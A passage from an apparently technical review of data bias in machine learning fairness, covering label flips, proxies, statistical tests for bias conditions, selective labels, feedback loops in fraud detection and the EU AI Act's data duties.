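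If the features reveal the group, q is close to 1 for its members and close to 0 for everyone else, so the wrong labels affect predictions almost only for the mislabelled group. With f = 20% and a cutoff of 50%, its members need a true chance above 62.5% to receive a positive prediction. Once f exceeds 50%, none of them can reach the cutoff. This is why flipping 80% of the women's positives in Adult produced a gap of 52 points, close to the 55 from flipping all of them.

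If the features reveal little about the group, q is close to the group's share of the population for everyone, and detection falls in both groups. In Folktables the mislabelled group makes up 11% of the data, which limits the damage. Changing all of that group's positive labels to negative lowered detection from 79% to 66% in the group and from 83% to 75% among white people.

In Compas, about 60% of the defendants are black (Ceccon and colleagues print this figure as the share of white defendants, apparently by mistake). Relabelling all the black non-reoffenders as reoffenders therefore pushes almost everyone's score below the cutoff. With logistic regression, the share of non-reoffenders correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white ones. The support vector machine predicted that every defendant would reoffend, so its detection gap was zero,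 which is perfectly fair by this measure.

Ceccon and colleagues also compared removing a group with keeping it when 20% of its positives were mislabelled. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight comparisons, and they conclude that removing it may be preferable. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was larger than its standard deviation across repetitions only for marital status, where removing the group narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

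### Proxies and group predictability

Flipped labels had their largest effects in the four comparisons with a group predictability above 0.9. But high predictability is not harmful by itself. It is highest for sex in the NIH data, where the original detection gap was only 1 point. Predictability is about as high for marital status in Adult and for race in Crime, where the original gaps were 36 and 33 points. The main difference is prevalence, which is nearly equal for the two sexes in the NIH data but very unequal between the groups in the other two comparisons. A proxy allows an unaware model to treat groups differently, but the model learns to do so only if the data also contain a relevant difference between the groups, such as unequal prevalence.

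Ceccon and colleagues weakened the proxies by repeatedly deleting the feature most correlated with the protected attribute. Label flips then did less damage, especially on the Adult dataset, where the proxies had been strong. The deleted features may also have helped predict the label, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of proxies.

Deleting information about the group can also backfire, as it did when fraud was harder to spot in one group. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) presents a generator of synthetic data with adjustable biases. In one example, a university's admission test understates the ability of one group. A model that is given each applicant's group can correct for this.

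Jones and Glocker measured group predictability in eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a protected attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in one collection of chest X-rays. In chest X-rays, the AUC for age, race and sex was always at least 0.92. In skin photographs, it was 0.72 for sex, 0.80 for age and 0.89 for skin type.

Jones and Glocker then mislabelled 25% of one group's positives as negatives. For each combination, they trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all twenty on the original labels. Where group predictability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as predictability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed. However, in the collection with the highest predictability, accuracy also fell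 for men, although only women's labels were wrong. They suspect that the model had learned a separate rule for each sex and so had less data for each rule.

This agrees with the derivation above, but the apparent threshold at 0.9 may not be due to group predictability. All six combinations above it are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas, so the type of image could explain the difference. The harm can also be hard to see in accuracy. Ceccon and colleagues used the same skin collection but divided it differently by skin type. Relabelling 20% of the darker-skinned group's positives as negative lowered the group's detection rate from 61% to 53%. Only 19% of that group are positive, so the extra missed cases reduce its accuracy by about 1.5 points at most.

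### The Data Bias Profile

Ceccon and colleagues propose to describe a dataset's biases with three numbers, which they call a Data Bias Profile. *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. Group predictability measures the strength of the proxies. *Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. To calculate it, one trains a classifier to predict the label and compares how well it ranks positives above negatives within and between the groups. Let AUC(a,d) be the probability that a positive from the advantaged group a scores higher than a negative from the disadvantaged group d, and define the other three combinations in the same way. Then

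separation difference = ½ [AUC(a,a) − AUC(d,d)] + ½ [AUC(a,d) − AUC(d,a)]

The profile doesn't require clean labels, which helps because an organisation with biased labels rarely has a correct set to compare them with. When the researchers injected one bias at a time, each number generally rose with the bias it was meant to measure and stayed roughly level under the others. On Compas, however, the separation difference barely changed when they flipped labels.

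Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what the measure detects:

separation difference = ½ [AUC(a,a) + AUC(a,d)] − ½ [AUC(d,a) + AUC(d,d)]

The first bracket measures how well the advantaged group's positives rank against negatives from both groups, and the second does the same for the disadvantaged group's positives. The measure therefore compares the two groups' recorded positives and does not use true labels. In case (iii), if group A is the advantaged group and X is the score, with ties counting as half, the two averages are 0.80 and 0.65. The separation difference is therefore 0.15, even though every label is correct.

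Label errors can also leave the separation difference at zero. Suppose the two groups are identical, and someone relabels a random half of one group's positives as negatives. The remaining positives are a random sample of the originals, so they have the same distribution of features as the other group's positives. Any classifier that uses only the features gives both sets the same distribution of scores, so the separation difference is exactly zero. If the features include proxies, the model can learn to give the mislabelled group lower scores, and the separation difference is then no longer zero. Weak proxies may be why the separation difference hardly moved on Compas, although it rose on Folktables, where the proxies are about as weak.

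The separation difference thus detects a class-conditional difference if it affects how the positives score, but misses differences that exist only among the negatives. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish a distorted dataset from one that accurately records a difference between groups, yet they read the high value for marital status in Adult as "considerable label bias". The value may instead be high because married and unmarried high earners have different features.

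The profile may still help in choosing a repair. The Adult dataset, grouped by marital status, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, while Folktables had low values for both. Deleting the feature most correlated with the protected attribute greatly reduced unfairness on Adult and did little on Folktables, as expected from their profiles. But these are only two examples, and there are no thresholds for a worrying value, so the profile is better suited to comparing datasets than to approving one.

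### Which condition did the most harm

Wrong labels did the most harm in these experiments, especially when the features revealed who belonged to the mislabelled group, and removing people at random did the least. This ranking depends partly on how the researchers introduced the biases. Ceccon and colleagues, like Jones and Glocker, flipped labels only from positive to negative and only in one group. In all eight comparisons by Ceccon and colleagues, that group already had the lower rate of positives, so the label errors enlarged an existing disparity. When Pombal and colleagues used label errors to hide a real difference in fraud rates between groups, the models' error rates tended to become equal across groups.

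Random removal, by contrast, is the mildest form of underrepresentation, because it leaves the group's distribution of features and labels unchanged. Baumann and colleagues argue that it cannot create disparities alone, though it may worsen existing ones, while selective removal may create them on its own. Their generator therefore keeps the members of the disadvantaged group who have the fewest resources, such as the lowest incomes. A lender's records could be selective in this way if richer members of a minority borrowed elsewhere, and Ceccon and colleagues' results provide little evidence about such a dataset.

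In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used Baumann and colleagues' generator to create six settings with different combinations of unequal group sizes, historical bias and measurement bias. They adjusted the strength of the biases until unfairness was high, so the settings can't show which bias is worst at a comparable strength. They mainly studied how well fairness repairs work on synthetic data with differential privacy. Across three real datasets and one generated one, the repairs reduced the detection gap by an average of 12 points but widened the accuracy gap by 2.

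Unaltered datasets give some evidence that group predictability matters. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) applied seven fairness repairs to 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more protected attributes, drawn from 44 datasets. They trained random forests to predict, from a dataset's properties, how much each repair would change the gap in error rates. Group predictability was influential for all seven repairs, while differences in prevalence were critical for some and negligible for others. These results concern the effect of repairs, so they don't show that strong proxies cause more unfairness in the first place.

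## Testing whether a dataset meets the conditions

Researchers who inject a bias into a dataset know which condition holds, but anyone else has to infer it from a sample. Pombal and colleagues read ≠ as a statistically significant difference, and their definitions set no minimum size for it. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5% of samples.

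### Significance and size

For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people with an overall prevalence of p, a gap in prevalence is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

With 250,000 people per group and a prevalence of 1%, a gap of 0.055 percentage points is enough for prevalence disparity, which is about 140 more frauds in one group than the 2,500 in the other. The smallest group in the fraud experiments had only about 1,250 applications in the test data. For a group of that size, the gap must reach about 0.55 points, ten times as much, however large the other group is.

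Suppose one bank has 250,000 applications in each group, with fraud rates of 1.00% and 1.06%. The difference is significant, so the data meet the condition. A second bank has a fraud rate of 1.00% among 123,750 applicants in one group and 1.44% among 1,250 in the other. This difference is not significant, so the data do not meet the condition, although the observed gap is about seven times as large.

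A 95% confidence interval is more informative. For the first bank it runs from just above 0 to 0.12 points, so any real gap is small. For the second it runs from −0.2 to 1.1 points, so fraud could be twice as common in the smaller group, or slightly rarer. To rule out a disparity worth worrying about, a bank should decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. The first bank could pass this check, but the second has too little data.

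Significance tests also produce false alarms. If groups are assigned at random ten times, as in the fraud experiments, there is a 40% chance that at least one assignment shows a difference in prevalence that is significant at the 5% level.

Statistics can't determine how large a gap must be to matter, and different measures of size can rank datasets differently. In the Adult census data, 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women have a high income, a gap of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 2.8. In the training data of Variant IV of the bank dataset, the fraud rates are 1.7% and 0.3%, a gap of 1.4 points but a ratio of 5.7. *A Principled Approach for a New Bias Measure* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2024) describes how this problem affected a US regulator of federal contractors. The regulator compared selection rates by their ratio, but its 2020 procedures treated differences under 3 points as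 not practically significant, because the ratio was unreliable when few people were selected. By that rule, none of the gaps in fraud rates in the bank data would be practically significant.

Scarone and colleagues propose a measure called Uniform Bias, which is 1 minus the group's prevalence divided by the overall prevalence. For women in the Adult data it is 0.55, because the data contain 1,179 women with a high income and would need 2,594 to match the overall rate. The measure is easy to interpret, but it depends on the group's size as well as the disparity in prevalence. If the fraud rate is 2% among older applicants and 1% among younger ones, the measure for the older group is −0.67 when they make up 20% of applicants and −0.33 when they make up half.

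### Testing for a class-conditional difference

Testing for prevalence disparity only requires comparing two proportions, with an exact test if there are few positives. A class-conditional difference is harder to test for because it concerns the whole distribution of the features. Testing 30 features one at a time, among frauds and again among honest applications, means 60 tests and about three false alarms at the 5% level. These tests would also miss differences that exist only in combinations of features.

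A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a version that uses a classifier, an idea it traces to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. Here, we take only the fraudulent applications, train a classifier on half of them to predict each applicant's group from the features, and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the classifier can do no better than chance, and the number of correct predictions behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. We then repeat the procedure for the honest applications.

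With 500,000 applications, equal groups and 1% fraud, there are 2,500 frauds to test on, and accuracy above 51.6% is significant. Among honest applications the threshold is only 50.2%, because there are 99 times as many. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 52% would detect a difference between groups about 64% of the time among frauds and practically always among honest applications. Accuracy is also an easily understood measure of how large the difference is. In case (iii) from the earlier sections, the best guess of a person's group is right 65% of the time among positives and 60% among negatives.

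The test has to be run separately for each label because prevalence disparity alone can make the overall distribution of features differ between groups, as in case (ii). Group predictability in the Data Bias Profile is the same kind of test, but it pools the labels. To test the base condition, one would instead give the classifier both the features and the label.

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the groups are equally large. If 80% of the honest applicants are younger, a classifier that always guesses "younger" is right 80% of the time. One can either discard records until the groups match in size or use a *permutation test*, which works with any measure, including AUC. This test randomly shuffles group memberships among people with the same label, repeats the analysis many times and checks whether the real result stands out from the shuffled ones. According to *Two-sample test based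 on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), the accuracy test is also unsuitable for small datasets, because it sets aside part of the sample for training, and has low power, because accuracy moves in discrete steps. A poor result may also reflect a poor classifier, so it doesn't prove that the groups are alike.

An existing unaware classifier offers a simpler but partial test. If its true detection rates differ between groups, the features of the positives must be distributed differently in each group. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, calculate how much data it takes to measure such a difference. In their example, the smaller group makes up 20% of the data, 20% of each group is positive, and the detection rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating this gap to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at least 96,000 labelled cases. If only 1% of each group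 were positive, as in a fraud dataset, the same calculation gives about two million. On four real datasets, estimates from 50 to 200 labelled cases were often several times too large or had the wrong sign.

### Comparing people with the same features

We can also test whether Y is independent of Z given X, meaning that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in every group. This is straightforward when X is a single yes-or-no feature. In case (ii), we compare the groups' rates of positive labels among people with X = 1, which are 47% and 67%, do the same for people with X = 0, and combine the results. When X is continuous, such as an exact income, nobody in one group has exactly the same value as anyone in the other.

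Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no general test can overcome this. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Y and Z are independent given a continuous X, then it detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. It therefore does no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases.

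The proof works by hiding one variable inside another. Suppose a test often detects that the label depends on the group among people with similar incomes. We change every income by a tiny fraction of a cent, so that some digit far beyond the decimal point is even for group A and odd for group B. Income now determines the group exactly, so the group adds no information about the label once we know income, and Y and Z are independent given X. But the incomes have hardly changed, so the test still reports dependence about as often as before, and every such report is now false. A test that keeps its false positive rate to 5% even on such data therefore can't have detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time. The full proof adds noise so that income stays continuous, and uses many possible encodings to deal with tests that react to tiny changes.

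Despite the theorem, researchers can run a useful test for such dependence if they assume that the chance of a positive label changes smoothly with income. This assumption rules out the altered data, where the chance jumps back and forth between incomes that differ by less than a cent, but the limit on false alarms then depends on the assumption. The theorem does not apply to features with finitely many values, but they pose a similar practical problem. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so most of a bank's 500,000 applicants may have no exact match.

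Shah and Peters propose a test that uses ordinary prediction methods to predict the label and the group separately from the features, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each person. If Y and Z are independent given X, these products average zero. The test is reliable if the two predictions together become accurate quickly enough as the sample grows. In case (ii), with group B coded as 1 and group A as 0, the average product is 0.015, almost five standard errors from zero. But differences in opposite directions can cancel. In case (iii), people in group B have a lower chance of a positive label than those in group A when X = 1 but a higher chance when X = 0, and the smaller effect cancels about half of the larger one in the average.

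*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) extends the impossibility result to samples with a fixed number of people from each group. One of its solutions reweights one group so that its features have the same distribution as the other group's, then compares the groups' joint distributions of features and label. This requires good estimates of the weights and some people from both groups at every feature value. When group membership can be predicted almost perfectly from the features, as sex can from chest X-rays, a few people receive very large weights.

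The impossibility result does not apply to class-conditional difference because this condition compares people with the same label, and the label has only two values. This is a practical advantage of splitting the joint distribution by label first.

### Wrong labels, group sizes and changes over time

The noisy-labels condition compares recorded labels with true labels, which the dataset doesn't contain, so no test on the dataset alone can establish it. A bank needs outside information, such as a random sample of cases that investigators check again. If they recheck 100 recorded frauds in a group and find that 10 were honest, the error rate among that group's recorded frauds is probably between about 4% and 16%. Rejected applications may be impossible to recheck. A bank could instead open a random few of the accounts it would normally refuse and wait for the outcome, though this would let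 some fraud through.

The retraining simulation in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* shows how misleading recorded labels can be. Those labels counted every rejection as fraud, and Pombal and colleagues set the cutoff so that the overall false positive rate on them was 5%. On the true labels, the older group's false positive rate rose from 8% to 30% over four rounds.

Testing for group-size disparity is easy but hardly worthwhile, because even tiny differences are statistically significant in a large dataset. With 500,000 people in two groups, a share of 50.14% is significantly different from half.

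If ≠ is read as "significantly different", two datasets can meet the definition of train-deployment disparity only because they differ in size, since the definition compares the sets of conditions that hold in each. Suppose the fraud rates of two equally large groups differ by 0.09 percentage points both in 375,000 training applications and in 125,000 test applications. The gap is significant in the training data, where the threshold is 0.064 points, but not in the test data, where it is 0.11, so the data meet the definition even though the gap is the same. Testing directly whether the gap has changed avoids this problem.

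### Choices that change the answer

Dividing a continuous attribute into groups can hide a disparity. Suppose a bank has 100,000 applicants in each of three age bands, with fraud rates of 1.6% under 35, 0.8% from 35 to 50 and 1.2% over 50. If the bank splits applicants at 50, the rate is 1.2% on both sides and there is no prevalence disparity. If it splits them at 35, the rates are 1.6% and 1.0%. An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most striking one will also find disparities that are due to chance. It is better to choose the split in advance, or to compare the ages of fraudulent and honest applicants directly. Here, 44% of the fraudulent applicants are under 35, against 33% of the honest ones.

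The results also depend on which features X includes. Adding a feature can create a class-conditional difference but never remove one, since any difference in the original features is still there. If X includes the protected attribute itself, the condition holds automatically. However, adding a feature can remove a dependence between Y and Z given X. In case (ii) this dependence is strong, but it vanishes if we add a feature that reveals the group completely, such as home language in the earlier example, because Z then adds no information. A bank could therefore pass a test of whether Y is independent of Z given X by adding a perfect proxy.

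Combinations of attributes can show a disparity when each attribute alone shows none. In this constructed example there are 1,000 people in each combination, and the table gives the share of positives:

| | Women | Men | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born in the country | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Born abroad | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| All | 15% | 15% | 15% |

*A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (Scarone, Viola and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about gender and race and extends Uniform Bias to any number of attributes. But the groups quickly become small as attributes are added. Five attributes with three values each give 243 combinations. If a bank has 500,000 applications spread evenly across them, and 1% are fraudulent overall, each combination has about 2,060 applications, about 20 of them fraudulent. Testing every combination at the 5% level gives about 12 false alarms. A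 stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but then a combination's fraud rate has to reach about 1.8% to differ significantly from the overall rate.

### When the protected attribute is missing

All of these tests need Z, which many organisations don't have. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that US lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses using census data, as the US consumer finance regulator did in a car loan case that ended in a $98 million settlement.

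Kallus and colleagues prove that such data generally can't determine the size of a disparity, only a range for it. Their results concern decisions, but the arithmetic is the same for labels. Suppose 1,000 people live in each of two districts. Group A makes up 80% of the first district, where 100 people are positive, and 20% of the second, where 200 are. If group made no difference within a district, the prevalence would be 12% in group A and 18% in group B. But all 300 positives could belong to group A or all to group B, so either group's prevalence could be anything from 0% to 30%, and even the direction of the disparity is unknown. If the districts were 99% and 1% group A, the range would shrink to 9–11% for group A and 19–21% for group B. Narrowing these ranges further requires a better proxy or more assumptions, because adding people with the same mixture of groups would not change them.

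### The duty to examine data in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a bank retrains on its own rejections. The data must also be sufficiently representative, as free of errors as possible, and have "appropriate statistical properties" for the people the system will be used on. The article doesn't specify a test, a significance level or a tolerable difference.

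These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same regulation added Article 4a, which already applies. It allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Article 4a also gives this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

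The bank in the fraud experiments would probably fall outside Article 10, because Annex III (*AI Act Documents*) classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, the exemption applies when fraud detection is the system's main intended purpose.

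## Label error, selection and real group differences that produce the same data

Tests on a dataset describe its records, but identical records can come from very different groups of people. Take group B in case (ii), and let a positive be a fraudulent application and X = 1 an invalid phone number. The bank may have labelled everyone correctly. Or it may have recorded 100 honest applications as fraud, 80 of them with an invalid number. Both histories leave the same records:

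| Group B | Records | Truth if all labels are correct | Truth if 100 labels are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud, invalid number | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Fraud, valid number | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Honest, invalid number | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Honest, valid number | 720 | 720 | 740 |
| Fraud rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Invalid numbers among honest applicants | 10% | 10% | 17.8% |

Group A is the same in both histories. It has 100 frauds and 900 honest applications, all correctly labelled. The number is invalid for 80% of the frauds and 10% of the honest applications.

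If all labels are correct, the data contain only prevalence disparity. If 100 labels are wrong, fraud is equally common in both groups, but honest applicants have invalid numbers more often in group B than in group A. The data then combine a class-conditional difference with label error.

Suppose the bank flags every application with an invalid number. If the labels are correct, it wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in group B, and 67% of its flags in that group are right. If 100 labels are wrong, the true rates are 17.8% and 33%. The bank would calculate 10% and 67% from its records in both cases. Collecting more applications wouldn't help it tell the cases apart, because the new records would have the same proportions.

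In criminal justice, the data behind tools such as COMPAS record only whether police re-arrested a defendant, not whether the defendant reoffended. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major factor. A gap in re-arrest rates may therefore reflect differences in offending, in policing or in both, and the mixture probably depends on the crime.

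### Selective labels

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank, for example, can observe repayment only among the applicants it accepts.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the company could check the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for loans that the officer had refused but the model would have approved, so it couldn't tell how much risk it would take on by lending to more people.

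In insurance, by contrast, the flagged cases have reliable labels and the rest do not. Insurers can establish fraud with high certainty only for the claims they investigate, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) point out in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*.

One response is to measure fairness only on cases with a known outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this guarantees nothing about fairness in the whole population. It cannot detect a gap in equal opportunity, which in lending compares the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who get a loan. Only people who got a loan have a known outcome, so the measured share is 100% in every group and the measured gap is always zero.

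Another response is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error this adds to a group's estimated repayment rate is the share of the group that the lender rejected, multiplied by the model's average error on those people. Suppose the model understates the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups. If the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other, the estimated rates are 6 points too low for the first group and 2 points too low for the second. The same model error in both groups therefore creates a false gap of 4 points between them.

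### A model that learns from its own flags

A third approach, common among fraud teams, is to count every rejected application as fraud. In the retraining simulation mentioned earlier, Pombal and colleagues trained a first model on three months of data with the original labels, used the fourth month to choose its settings and cutoff, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this process for four steps in total, moving forward one month each time. After the first step, they labeled as fraud every application in the training and validation data that an earlier model had flagged, along with the frauds it had missed. At each step they kept the best of 50 LightGBM configurations.

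By the last step, the older group's false positive rate on the original labels had reached 30%. The cutoff kept the overall rate on the recorded labels at 5%, so the operator would not have noticed the increase. The paper reports that the true rates roughly tripled in both groups, but it gives 15% for the younger group at both the first and last steps, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The original labels come from a working bank, so they may contain some errors of the same kind.

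Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the first model catches 75 of them while also flagging 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 495 people. If the bank records everyone flagged as a fraud and later discovers the 25 frauds the model missed, it has 595 recorded frauds, of which about 83% are honest applicants. The next model learns to flag people who resemble them. If it flags 80% of those 495 people again, or 396, the bank doesn't count them as mistakes because it has already recorded them as frauds. The model also flags 5% of the 9,405 people recorded as honest, another 470. The true false positive rate is now 8.7% (866 of 9,900), but the bank still measures 5%.

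Pombal and colleagues also tried a separate cutoff for each group, chosen to equalise false positive rates on the recorded labels. The gap between the groups' true false positive rates still tended to widen as wrong labels accumulated. Discarding older training data, which many companies do to save storage, seemed to bring the rates measured on recorded labels closer to the true rates but increased the disparity between the groups.

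### What the records can rule out

Some explanations limit what the data can look like. In *How to be fair*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) suppose that the observed dataset is a distorted record of a fair world, and work out which datasets each kind of distortion could produce. They consider two fair worlds. In one, positive labels are equally common in every group. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, although positive labels may be more common in some groups. The distortion is either label error, which changes some labels, or selection, which leaves some people out. They assume that the chance of an error or omission depends only on a person's true label and group.

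Take label error in a world of equal prevalence. Let e be the share of a group's true negatives that someone records as positive, and k the share of its true positives that someone correctly records as positive, with k larger than e. Among people with any given features, the recorded share of positives must then lie between e and k. If m is the lowest recorded share for any feature value and M the highest, e is at most m and k is at least M. With a recorded prevalence of r, the group's true prevalence must therefore lie between

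(r − m)/(1 − m) and r/M

If the true prevalence is the same in every group, the groups' intervals must share at least one value. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two small invented datasets in which the only feature is a person's highest degree. The table gives the number of people with a positive label.

| | Dataset a, men | Dataset a, women | Dataset b, men | Dataset b, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
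| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) | 50 of 90 (56%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
| Possible true prevalence | 71% | 27% to 41% | 33% to 83% | 17% to 67% |

In dataset a, no man with only a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate has one. Under the model, this rules out label errors among men, so the true prevalence is 71% among men and at most 41% among women. Label error therefore cannot have produced dataset a from equal true prevalences. It could have produced dataset b from any common prevalence between 33% and 67%.

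In their proof, Favier and colleagues require k to exceed e "without loss of generality", but the requirement matters more than that phrase implies, because labels that are mostly backwards in one group can violate it. If the true prevalence among women in dataset a were 71%, and someone had recorded 95% of the true negatives as positive and all the true positives as negative, the recorded prevalence would be 27%. Such labels are implausible, but ruling them out requires knowing how people assigned them.

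The results are reversed if we assume a fair world in which people with the same features have equal chances of a positive label, whatever their group. Label error then makes the recorded rates in one group a linear function of those in the other. In dataset a, the rate for women is two-thirds of the rate for men at every degree, which is what we would see if someone had mislabelled a third of the women's positives. Dataset b does not fit a line, because men and women have equal rates at the bachelor's and doctoral levels but not at the master's level. This test needs at least three feature values, because a single yes-or-no feature gives only two points, which always lie on a line.

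### Selection can always explain a gap in prevalence

Selection multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by the share of its positives that reach the dataset divided by the share of its negatives that do. Favier and colleagues show that, because this ratio can take any positive value, selection can turn equal prevalence into any gap in recorded prevalence, except when a group's recorded labels are all the same.

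Selection is a third possible explanation for group B's records. Suppose 2,000 people in the group applied, 200 of them fraudulently, and the phone number was invalid for 80% of the fraudulent applications and 10% of the honest ones, as in group A. Suppose also that 1,000 of the honest applications never reached the dataset, and that whether the number was valid had no effect on which ones were missing. That leaves 80 honest applications with an invalid number and 720 with a valid one. The records are the same as before, but there is no real difference between the groups and every label is correct.

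Favier and colleagues suggest that selection played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's system for choosing whom to audit disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may have reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same conduct.

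Selection is easier to rule out if people with the same features are treated equally in the fair world. Selection can then explain the data only if the ratio of one group's odds to the other's is the same at every feature value. In dataset b, the ratio of men's odds to women's is 1 at the bachelor's level and 4 at the master's level, so selection can't explain it. Dataset a also fails this test, because the ratio is 3 at the master's level and infinite at the doctoral level.

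If selection has occurred, forcing equal outcomes on the recorded data can make a correct model worse. Suppose a model has learned the true chances of fraud in the history with missing applications, which are 47% with an invalid number and 2.4% with a valid one. On the recorded data, its average score is 10% in group A and 13.1% in group B, because honest applicants with valid numbers are the people most often missing from group B. Adjusting the model until these averages match makes its estimates less accurate. In theory, this kind of selection can be undone by reweighing, which weights each combination of group and label so that the two become independent. In Favier and colleagues' experiments with random forests, reweighing did worse than they expected, and they could not fully explain why.

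All of these tests assume that errors and omissions are unrelated to the features. For group B in case (ii), the interval for the true fraud rate runs from 15.6% to 30%, which excludes the true rate of 10% in the history with 100 wrong labels. The interval is wrong there because the bank made most of its errors on people with invalid numbers. A bank that trains on its own rejections will make errors of this kind, since it rejects people because of their features. If errors may depend on the features in any way, the records are compatible with every true prevalence. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not fit real data, and that their conditions require exact knowledge of the recorded probabilities, which no finite sample provides.

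### Errors in measuring features

The features can be wrong too. Suppose groups A and B are identical, but the bank's software misses half of the invalid phone numbers in group B, perhaps because it handles foreign numbers badly. The records then show an invalid number for 40% of group B's frauds and 5% of its honest applications, compared with 80% and 10% in group A. This is a class-conditional difference, and the same records would result if people in group B really had invalid numbers less often.

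The 2022 taxonomy has no condition for mismeasured features, and its noisy-labels formula cannot distinguish them from wrong labels. The formula compares the recorded and true probabilities of a positive label given X, and an error in either X or Y can make the two differ. In this example, 6.6% of group B's applicants whose number appears valid are fraudulent, compared with 2.4% of those whose number is actually valid, so the formula is satisfied even though every label is correct.

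The two kinds of error differ in what an auditor can discover. If the software makes the same mistakes after the bank starts using the classifier, applicants experience the recorded error rates. An auditor can then see that the phone check catches 40% of fraud in group B and 80% in group A, even without knowing why. If the labels are wrong, however, the recorded error rates are wrong too.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study errors that affect only the training data. They ask whether a lender that enforces a fairness criterion on the faulty data also satisfies that criterion on the true data. In their work, a positive is a qualified applicant, and the label errors occur at random within a group.

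| Error in the training data | Criteria still met on the true data | Criteria violated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some qualified people in the disadvantaged group labelled unqualified | Equal selection rates, equal detection rates | Equal false positive rates |
| Some unqualified people in the advantaged group labelled qualified | Equal selection rates, equal false positive rates | Equal detection rates, in general |
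| Features understated for everyone in the disadvantaged group | Usually none | Usually all three |

Each fairness criterion uses only part of the data. If a random share of a group's qualified people are mislabelled as unqualified, those still labelled qualified are a representative sample, so a lender can match detection rates across groups correctly. But the people labelled unqualified now include some qualified ones, which distorts the false positive rate. Even if the lender matches detection rates, it still sets its cutoffs too high and accepts too few people from both groups. In an experiment with US credit scores, a lender with no fairness criterion would have rejected every black applicant at fairly low rates of label error, and every criterion tested prevented this.

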